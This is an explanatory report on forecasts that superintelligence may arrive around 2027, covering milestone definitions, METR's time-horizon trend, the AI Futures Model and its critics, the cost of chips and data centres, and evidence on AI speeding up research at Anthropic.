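# Forecasts of superintelligence by 2027 and the buildout of chips and data centres

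## What superintelligence timelines measure, and the units of compute

Superintelligence is AI, not yet built, that is much better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. A superintelligence timeline is a forecast of when someone will build it, or of when AI will reach a lesser milestone on the way. A number of forecasters now put substantial probability on 2027 or 2028. The date matters in practice because companies and governments are buying chips and building data centres (the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models) partly in the belief that superintelligence is near. It is hard to say how much of this buildout depends on that belief, since AI companies also have customers paying for their existing models.

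Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the older and looser term, for AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Definitions of it vary enough to move a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post in which a small forecasting group sets out its mathematical model, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task without help, and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every human occupation. The first achievement would seem to more or less bring about the second, so much of the 69-year gap apparently came from the wording of the question.

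### From automated coding to superintelligence

Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the word AGI and instead forecasts a series of narrower milestones. The first is the Automated Coder (AC), which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's forecasting model uses a stricter test. With no human coders and 5% of the company's computers, the AI must do the work as fast as human coders would without AI. A company with an AC can turn an idea into a running experiment much sooner, but people still choose the experiments, and the experiments still have to wait for chips.

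Research taste is AI researchers' term for a sense of which directions to pursue, which experiments to run and what to make of the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can code like an AC and has the research taste of the best human researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a company with SARs as one that would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. Such a company could run its whole research programme without people, and its AI systems would be producing their own successors. This is called recursive self-improvement, and most of the argument about fast timelines is over how quickly it would go.

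Both milestones concern only AI research, whereas Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of intellectual work. Under the project's test, a system qualifies if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Because there might not be enough chips to automate all these jobs at once, the system only has to be able to automate any tenth of them at a time, using half of the country's AI computers.

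Artificial superintelligence (ASI) comes last, and the AI Futures Project quantifies "much better" in its definition. The gap between an ASI and the best humans has to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. For skill at AI research, the project states a version of this rule in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread around an average. If the best researcher at a company is 3 standard deviations above the median one, an AI that satisfies the rule is another 6 above the best, at 9. No human is that skilled, so the figure serves more to define the term than as something anyone could measure. A company with an ASI could take on problems that it could not solve by hiring people at any salary.

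A forecast date for one milestone therefore doesn't give the date of the next. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, gave a 30% chance that the step from AC to ASI would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. In some of the model's simulations AI goes from SAR to ASI in months, while in others the acceleration dies out until more chips arrive. The project also describes its conversion from skill at AI research to general ability as "very rough", so its TED-AI and ASI dates are less certain than its AC dates. Other writers forecast different milestones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, lists among them the first large effects on the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

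### The most likely year and the median

A careful timeline is a probability distribution, with some chance for each year and some for "never". People usually quote a single year from it, and it matters which. Here is an invented forecast for some milestone, as seen from the end of 2026:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
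| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031–2040 | 25% | 80% |
| Later, or never | 20% | 100% |

This forecaster considers 2027 the most likely single year for the milestone, which makes it the mode, or modal year, but still thinks it 80% likely that 2027 will pass without the milestone. The median, the date by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, falls in 2030. It is later than the mode because the distribution is lopsided. The milestone cannot arrive earlier than now, but there is no limit to how late it can be, and the combined probability of the many late years makes the median later even though no one of those years is likely.

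Real forecasts have this shape, and are often more skewed. In December 2025, Lifland's forecast for the AC milestone had a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The first two dates are five years apart, while the last two are more than fifty years apart.

This confusion has affected the best-known forecast of this kind, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI goes from automating its coding to superintelligence during 2027. In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year when they published the forecast and that their medians had been somewhat later. At publication, Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, had a median of 2028 for AGI, and Lifland had 2031. When the group later published later dates, several newspapers compared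 the old mode with a figure from the new model. That figure came from a single run with every input at its median value, which can differ a good deal from the median of thousands of runs. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrects the comparison by using medians for both dates. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

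### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Many timelines are conditional. When Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, they added "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Suppose a forecaster thinks a slowdown is 30% likely, and gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without one and a 10% chance with one. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. She can therefore say that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody slows down, and still think it probably won't arrive that year. If governments imposed a pause in spring 2027, nobody could use the year's outcome to test her forecast for a year without a slowdown.

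A forecast can also be conditional on evidence. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has estimated how much AI is speeding up work at the AI company Anthropic. The same post keeps only the runs of the AI Futures Model that are consistent with this estimate, and the median date for SAR in those runs is February 2027. That date depends on METR's estimate, so any error in the estimate directly affects it.

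### Chips, buildings and power

The milestones above specify amounts of computing (5% of a company's computers, half of a country's), and the forecasts depend on how fast those amounts grow. Compute means processing capacity. AI companies use it for training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step until it performs well, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer a question or do a job. Forecasters also use the term effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A company that doubles its chips and finds methods four times as efficient has eight times the effective compute.

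The common unit for comparing chips is the H100, an Nvidia processor. A newer chip with 2.5 times its processing power counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. One H100 performs roughly 10^15 arithmetic operations a second at the precision that AI training commonly uses, and draws up to 700 watts.

A building with 100,000 H100s would draw 140 megawatts, or 0.14 gigawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip including the servers, network and cooling. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and would run about 710,000 H100s on the same assumption. As round figures, assume $30,000 for each chip, $10,000 for its share of the servers and network, and $10 million per megawatt for the building with its power and cooling equipment. The chips then cost $3 billion, the servers and network $1 billion, and the building $1.4 billion, for a total of $5.4 billion. A full gigawatt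 would cost nearly $39 billion. All of this is capital expenditure, or capex, meaning money spent on things that last for years, and it excludes electricity and salaries. Newer chips do more work per watt and change these figures, so an announcement in gigawatts can't be converted into H100-equivalents without knowing which chips will be installed.

Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3 × 10^23 operations, and that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2 × 10^25. Agent-1, the model that their fictional company trains, takes 4 × 10^27, two hundred times as much as GPT-4. If the building's 100,000 chips do useful work at 40% of their top speed, they could train GPT-4 in about six days, but Agent-1 would take more than three years. A gigawatt of the same chips could train Agent-1 in a little over five months. A forecaster who expects a model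 of that size by a given date is in effect expecting someone to have built a data centre on that scale beforehand.

AI companies tend to report revenue as a run rate, which is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue in early February 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. If the figure comes from a single month, that month brought in a little over $200 million. The product had been on sale for nine months and had grown quickly, so customers must have paid well under $2.5 billion in total since its launch.

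### How the date has moved

Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, had a median forecast of 2027 for AGI from December 2022. The 2027 date became much more widely known in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, published the long essay *Situational Awareness*. He extrapolated from past growth in effective compute, found AGI by 2027 plausible, and argued that superintelligence could follow soon after, once AI took over AI research.

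By spring 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes Anthropic as the only AI company with an official timeline, as far as its author knows, and expresses doubt about the date. *AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025.

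For the rest of that year the forecasters behind the scenario moved away from its title. The AI Futures Project has published the medians of both men for AGI, by which it means roughly TED-AI:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
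| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The group's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old model had. The group attributed most of that change to better modelling and less to developments in AI.

In 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again, slowly at first. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder (AC) moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. As late as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their timelines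 had become only slightly shorter.

Then, on 5 November, METR published its finding that AI development at Anthropic was going about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. Five days later, the forecast returned to 2027. In August even Kokotajlo, the boldest of the group, had given SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Now all of the post's authors thought SAR likely in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so even the people most alarmed were not certain. The press quickly picked up the forecast. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported it for the military news site Defense One under a headline about superintelligent AI arriving "as soon as next year", which gives only the early end of the distribution.

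Others following the same news did not go as far. thezvi put SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, and that OpenAI, using a similar measure and richer data, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks in practice than the forecasts project.

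So a revised model can shift a median by about two years in nine months, and a single report can lead a group to bring its dates forward sharply in one week. It is fair to ask what such dates are based on. A data centre takes far longer to build than a forecast takes to change, so a company that waited for the forecasters to agree would have its chips too late if the early dates were right. It is also fair to ask what the dates cause, and how much of the present spending would have gone ahead without them.

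## How the 2027 forecasts were calculated

The best-known 2027 forecasts all extrapolate from a trend. Each depends on estimates of how capable AI is now, how fast it is improving and how capable it must become to reach the milestone, and changing any of these estimates changes the date. Aschenbrenner measured capability by the resources that go into a model. METR measures it by the length of the tasks a model can do, and the AI Futures Project has built its simulations largely on METR's measurements.

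### Counting orders of magnitude

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner added up the orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, by which effective compute would grow. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of the essay on a personal blog, sets out the arithmetic. The compute used to train the best models was growing by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2. Better algorithms added another half, so effective compute grew about tenfold a year. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and after nearly five years at that rate, effective compute would be roughly five orders of magnitude, or 100,000 times, greater by the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner expected this to produce another jump in ability as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

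Aschenbrenner then added a third kind of gain, which he called "unhobbling". This covers changes that let people get more out of abilities a model already has, such as training it on human ratings of its answers, letting it reason in writing before it answers, or giving it software tools. Such changes turn a chatbot into an agent, which can work through a job in many steps by itself. He treated them as separate jumps on top of the yearly growth, so they have no steady rate to extrapolate.

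The last step is weak, because only the comparison with earlier models suggests that five orders of magnitude more effective compute would be enough for an AI that does an AI researcher's job. The date is also sensitive to the growth rates. If compute and algorithms had each contributed 0.35 orders of magnitude a year, the total would not reach five until 2030.

Two years on, reviewers have mostly rated the essay's capability claims highly. When Aschenbrenner wrote it, the best score he could cite on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 60%, and he expected models to master the test within a generation or two. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 94.3% by May 2026. The review also credits him with foreseeing, before OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, how much models would gain from thinking for longer. It adds that anyone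 who followed the industry's analysts closely could have worked out most of his predictions.

In mid-2026, someone who runs a website tracking the essay's predictions graded eight of them in a second scorecard. This reviewer rated three as on track, including the growth of effective compute and the prediction that models would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026. The clear miss was the prediction that open-source models would fade, since the best were only three to six months behind. The reviewer left AGI by 2027 open because AI agents could code well but nobody had shown one doing research from start to finish on its own. The reviewers behind the two scorecards could therefore confirm the growth in inputs and the early test results, but not the step from there to an automated researcher.

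### The length of task an AI can do

METR's approach avoids part of this problem by measuring what models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which METR now calculates from 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do many of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results, on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In simplified form the curve is

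p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p reaches 0.8.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and a model with that horizon usually finishes them several times faster. It can't do every two-hour task, however. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are also new to each task, so an engineer who knows the code would often be quicker. The tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and AI agents do worse on messier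 work. One of the method's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

The horizon has nonetheless grown steadily, doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Some of this apparent acceleration came from the new tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the measured growth between them faster.

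### From three hours to a year of work

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster has to choose the horizon at which AI could take over the coding at an AI company. If the best model had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in early May 2026, and the milestone requires one work-year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 645, which is about 9.3 doublings. This takes 830 days, until August 2028, if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and until October 2031 if it doubles every seven months.

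This calculation assumes exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same amount of time. Some forecasters prefer a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table shows both curves, assuming that each superexponential doubling takes 10% less time than the last. It also shows how the dates change if the milestone needs ten work-years.

| First doubling takes | 1 work-year, exponential | 1 work-year, superexponential | 10 work-years, exponential | 10 work-years, superexponential |
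|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | August 2028 | November 2027 | June 2029 | February 2028 |
| 4 months | June 2029 | June 2028 | July 2030 | October 2028 |
| 7 months | October 2031 | January 2030 | September 2033 | August 2030 |

All twelve dates start from the same measurement and range from November 2027 to September 2033. The choice of threshold matters much less on the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes four months, raising the threshold from one work-year to ten delays the exponential forecast by 13 months but the superexponential forecast by only about four, because the last doublings on the superexponential curve take so little time.

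METR itself fits an exponential, which matched the data in its March 2025 paper much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. The argument for superexponential growth is mostly conceptual. A person who can manage a one-month project probably needs few new skills for a two-month one, while going from a one-day task to a two-day task may take more of them. On one reading, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the curve would have to reach infinity at some point. But people also succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR scores an AI by whether it succeeds, not by whether it beats a person, so even a superhuman AI might have a finite horizon.

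In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave two reasons to doubt that the faster doubling since 2024 is direct evidence for the superexponential curve. First, progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, including ones that nobody expects to grow superexponentially. Second, AI companies began around 2024 to spend much more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, and this is another plausible cause of the faster doubling. They can't keep increasing that spending as quickly once it makes up most of their training budget, so if it is the cause, the doubling time should lengthen again.

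New measurements may not settle the question, because METR's tasks are nearly too easy for the best models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks hard enough for the model to fail. But only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of those, relying on estimates for the others. When a model succeeds at almost everything, its horizon depends largely on a few long tasks and the assumed shape of the curve.

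Measurements of shorter horizons were already uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released in late 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. METR (2026) later corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, which lowered them by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 20% error in the starting point alone would move a forecast by little more than a month. An error in the trend is a larger danger because it is repeated with every doubling. Assuming 109 days per doubling instead of 89 delays the forecast date for a one-work-year horizon by six months. METR (2026) reported in February that even the enlarged task set was nearly saturated and that it would have to design longer tasks. Building longer tasks and timing people on them costs far more, and Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given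 up on measuring horizons by 2027.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used METR's trend to support the dates in *AI 2027*. Its milestone was a superhuman coder (SC), which is more demanding than the Automated Coder. A company with an SC could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

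Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had in March 2025, and a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between the long-run trend and the faster recent one. Lifland thought a superhuman coder (SC) would need a horizon of ten years on METR's tasks, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Lifland gave exponential and superexponential growth a 45% chance each, and growth that slows down 10%. They added about four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies may have better models than they have released. They also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research along the way. They then ran the calculation many times on a computer, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from ranges they had chosen. Both medians were 2027, and Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2025 to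 2039.

The assumed speedup of research made the forecast dates much earlier. With it, Lifland's central inputs gave an SC in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and September 2028 on the exponential one. Without it, those dates move to roughly mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a second method, which they called benchmarks and gaps. They first estimated when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. They then estimated how many more months it would take to get from there to an SC at the 2024 pace of progress. Lifland allowed 18 months for reaching month-long tasks, 6 for learning to work without ready-made tests of the code, 6.9 for becoming fast and cheap enough, and smaller amounts for other gaps, including 5.5 months for anything he had overlooked. Personal judgements about the gaps shifted the forecast by several years.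 Lifland's estimates add up to about 42 months, and his median date for an SC was 2028. Those of the forecasting company FutureSearch add up to about 75 months, and its median date was 2032. Jurkovic's median date was 2027.

### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of this model, after reading its code as well as the written description. The main target was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less, even infinitely many doublings take only

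T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / 0.1 = 10T

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, by the end of 2028, whatever the starting horizon or threshold. Another reader changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The 10% figure strongly influenced the result, yet Lifland and Jurkovic gave it no range of uncertainty and little justification.

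titotal also ran the assumed speedup of research backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster. Because the code applied this speedup to every run, the "exponential" forecasts were in fact superexponential as well. In the second method, the simulation never used the curve that the forecasters had fitted to RE-Bench scores, and took dates that they had chosen by judgement instead. A graph that the group had shared widely did not come from the model at all. Finally, titotal fitted two different three-parameter curves to METR's data. They matched it about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. With so few data points, titotal thought, a forecaster could support almost any date by adding plausible assumptions.

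Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They conceded that the graph was misleading, dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth, agreed to explain the "exponential" runs better and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They disagreed with titotal on the central points. They argued that nobody has data on some of the most important factors, so a forecaster has to estimate them or leave them out, and leaving them out is also an assumption. They considered the model the "least bad" one available, and said it gave more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 even if one ruled out any built-in superexponential growth.

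That defence supports the modest claim that 2027 was possible, but it doesn't show that the calculation could distinguish 2027 from 2032. In December 2025 the forecasters disclosed an error in the code for the speedup of research, which supported titotal's criticism of that part. In their example, AI should have multiplied the pace of research by 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code would have used 3.06. Fixing the error moved the median by about nine months, while switching to their new model moved it by years.

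### Adding chips and researchers to the trend

A METR extrapolation treats progress as a function of time, whereas the AI Futures Model makes it depend on what a company puts into research. The simulation, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), begins with projections of the leading company's compute and staff, which grow more slowly as chips, money, energy or recruits run short. Researchers, AI coders and experiments together make software more efficient, with diminishing returns because ideas get harder to find. Effective compute is this software efficiency multiplied by the compute used for training. The time horizon rises with effective compute until it is long enough for an Automated Coder (AC).

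Once a company has an AC, its progress towards a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) depends on the compute available for experiments and how fast AI's research taste improves. In 38% of simulations with Lifland's inputs, improvements in research taste after SAR are enough to make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last, without more chips. In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved, so further acceleration has to come from more compute or better coding.

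With each input at its median value, Lifland's version of the new model gave an SC in December 2031, five years later than the January 2027 date from the old model's superexponential run. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before the milestone. Three other changes added about a year each: slower growth in compute and staff, counting the compute that experiments need, and revised estimates of the horizon trend and related inputs.

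Lifland and Kokotajlo then adjusted the model's output by judgement. Lifland moved his median for an AC from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo moved his from 2029 to 2030. He felt that an AC could not be more than five years away, but mostly deferred to the model.

The forecasts still depend heavily on the shape of the horizon curve. When Kokotajlo replaced his superexponential trend with an exponential one, his model's date for an AC moved from 2029 to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for this sensitivity. Changing a single input, which sets how much easier or harder successive doublings become, could move the AC date from 2028 to 2049, and the note expresses doubt that anyone can define the time horizon well enough to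 estimate that input. The note's alternative model doesn't distinguish between coding and research taste, so it can't forecast what happens after SAR.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred another measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. The simplest version assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Lifland and colleagues work through it with Kokotajlo's inputs: an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an AC. The uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028 for an AC.

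The first number, the uplift, is difficult to estimate. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4 in a survey, but they may well have overestimated it. Putting 1.04 into the same formula gives spring 2030, and 4 gives September 2027.

The full model now combines forecasts anchored to the time horizon, to uplift and to AI companies' revenue. The December version of the revenue argument was a simple extrapolation from the leading companies' combined revenue of about $20 billion a year. If that revenue kept growing by a factor of 4.1 each year, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. In August all three anchors gave similar dates for an AC, which the authors found somewhat encouraging.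 This agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs and the same simulation used the results.

### Revisions and grades

The table lists the group's forecasts for full automation of coding. The 2025 rows before December refer to the superhuman coder, and the rows from December onwards refer to the easier AC milestone, so the December 2025 shift to later dates was larger than it looks.

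| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Not given for this milestone | 2030 | First published forecast |
| May 2025 | Not given for this milestone | 2029 or 2030, model output only (earlier 2027 or 2028) | Changes to the model after feedback |
| December 2025 | 2030 | Mid-2032 | New model with less speedup from AI and tighter limits on compute |
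| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster METR trend and strong new models |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added as evidence |

In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon grows exponentially and doubles every four months, the lower requirement alone would bring the date forward by about six months. The AI Futures Project also gave some weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who expected automation even sooner.

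The August dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and they are very uncertain. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Brendan Halstead, the third author, had a median of January 2029.

When the group graded *AI 2027* against events again in August, it raised its estimate of progress from 65% of the scenario's pace to 70–90%. In the scenario, superhuman coding arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace it would take 35 months and arrive in March 2028, and at 90% it would arrive in May 2027. The forecasters graded their own predictions, although many were specific enough for others to check. The grades cover only the scenario's early period, before AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up sharply, so a good score on the first year and a half is only weak evidence for the later pace.

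## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The later and faster part of the *AI 2027* scenario relies on a feedback loop. AI systems help a company's researchers find better algorithms, and those algorithms make the next AI system more capable and more helpful to the researchers. If each round of this loop takes less time than the last, a company could go from a good AI research assistant to superintelligence without installing any more chips, but if the rounds get longer, progress speeds up for a while and then slows.

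### When each round is shorter than the last

Better AI does more research per month, but each improvement also uses up an idea, and the ideas that remain tend to be harder to find. Which effect is larger depends on the returns to research, a number that forecasters often call r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles:

S = R^r

Here S is software efficiency, meaning how much a company gets out of a given set of chips, and R is all the research anyone has done so far. Both equal 1 at the start.

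Suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips. Whenever software efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, and research goes twice as fast. But each doubling also needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The factor is less than 1 when r is above 1, so the loop speeds up. It is more than 1 when r is below 1, so the loop slows down. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

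| r | Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | Length of the first four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

If r is 2, infinitely many doublings take 41 months, so the formula must stop holding at some point, presumably when the algorithms approach a limit on their efficiency. The AI Futures Model doesn't use this formula, but its median case, in which each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, corresponds to an r of about 0.8. The 38% of its simulations that keep accelerating on research taste alone correspond to an r above 1.

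The formula also assumes that people no longer do any of the work. While they still do some, the gains are much smaller. If AI did 80% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research overall would be only five times as fast. This is why forecasters pay so much attention to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the milestone at which a company could do without its human researchers.

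### Whether experiments hold research back

Testing an idea for a better algorithm means training models, which requires chips. If a project takes ten weeks, people might spend six of them planning, coding and interpreting results, and the other four waiting for experiments to run. An AI that did the people's work instantly would cut the project to four weeks, making it 2.5 times as fast. Adding a million more such AIs wouldn't shorten it further, because they would all be waiting for the same chips. On this view, AI stops speeding up its own development unless the company buys more compute, and progress then depends on how fast people make chips and build data centres.

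Forecasters who expect rapid progress reply that the four-week wait can shrink too. A researcher with better taste chooses experiments that are more likely to work, and learns more from each. If the AI needs half as many experiments, the wait falls to two weeks and the project goes five times as fast. More efficient algorithms let the same experiment run on less compute, and AI engineers can reduce the time that chips stand idle.

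The strength of this reply depends largely on whether results from small models carry over to large ones. If they often don't, a company has to test its ideas at close to full size, which grows with every generation. The historical record is a poor guide here because AI companies have added researchers and chips at the same time, making it hard to tell how much progress either would have produced alone.

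### Code, surveys and levels of automation

AI companies measure how much their own systems help them in several ways, all of which are easy to misread. The simplest is to count code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several standard economic models to estimate how much more each researcher was getting done, and all of them gave more than a twofold increase from coding agents alone. He had to assume that a line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagreed with both the modelling and the conclusion. People also write more code when it takes less effort, including tools and tests that they wouldn't have bothered with before.

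Companies can also ask staff how much AI speeds up their work. When Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) similarly criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The reported gains have kept growing. By autumn, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was double what they had reported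 a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

A figure of 12 is less far-fetched than it sounds, because staff could be right about their own work while the company as a whole moved only about twice as fast. In the ten-week project, people who worked 12 times as fast would finish their six weeks of work in half a week, then wait four weeks for the experiments. The project would take 4.5 weeks, a speedup of 2.2.

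Anthropic also rates its research tasks by how much of the work Claude does. In September 2026 it said that Claude had led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated the data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and six months is a short period from which to project a trend. Progress may also depend most on the tasks that AI takes over last.

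### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff carried out the most thorough check on these claims so far, working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free. METR published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

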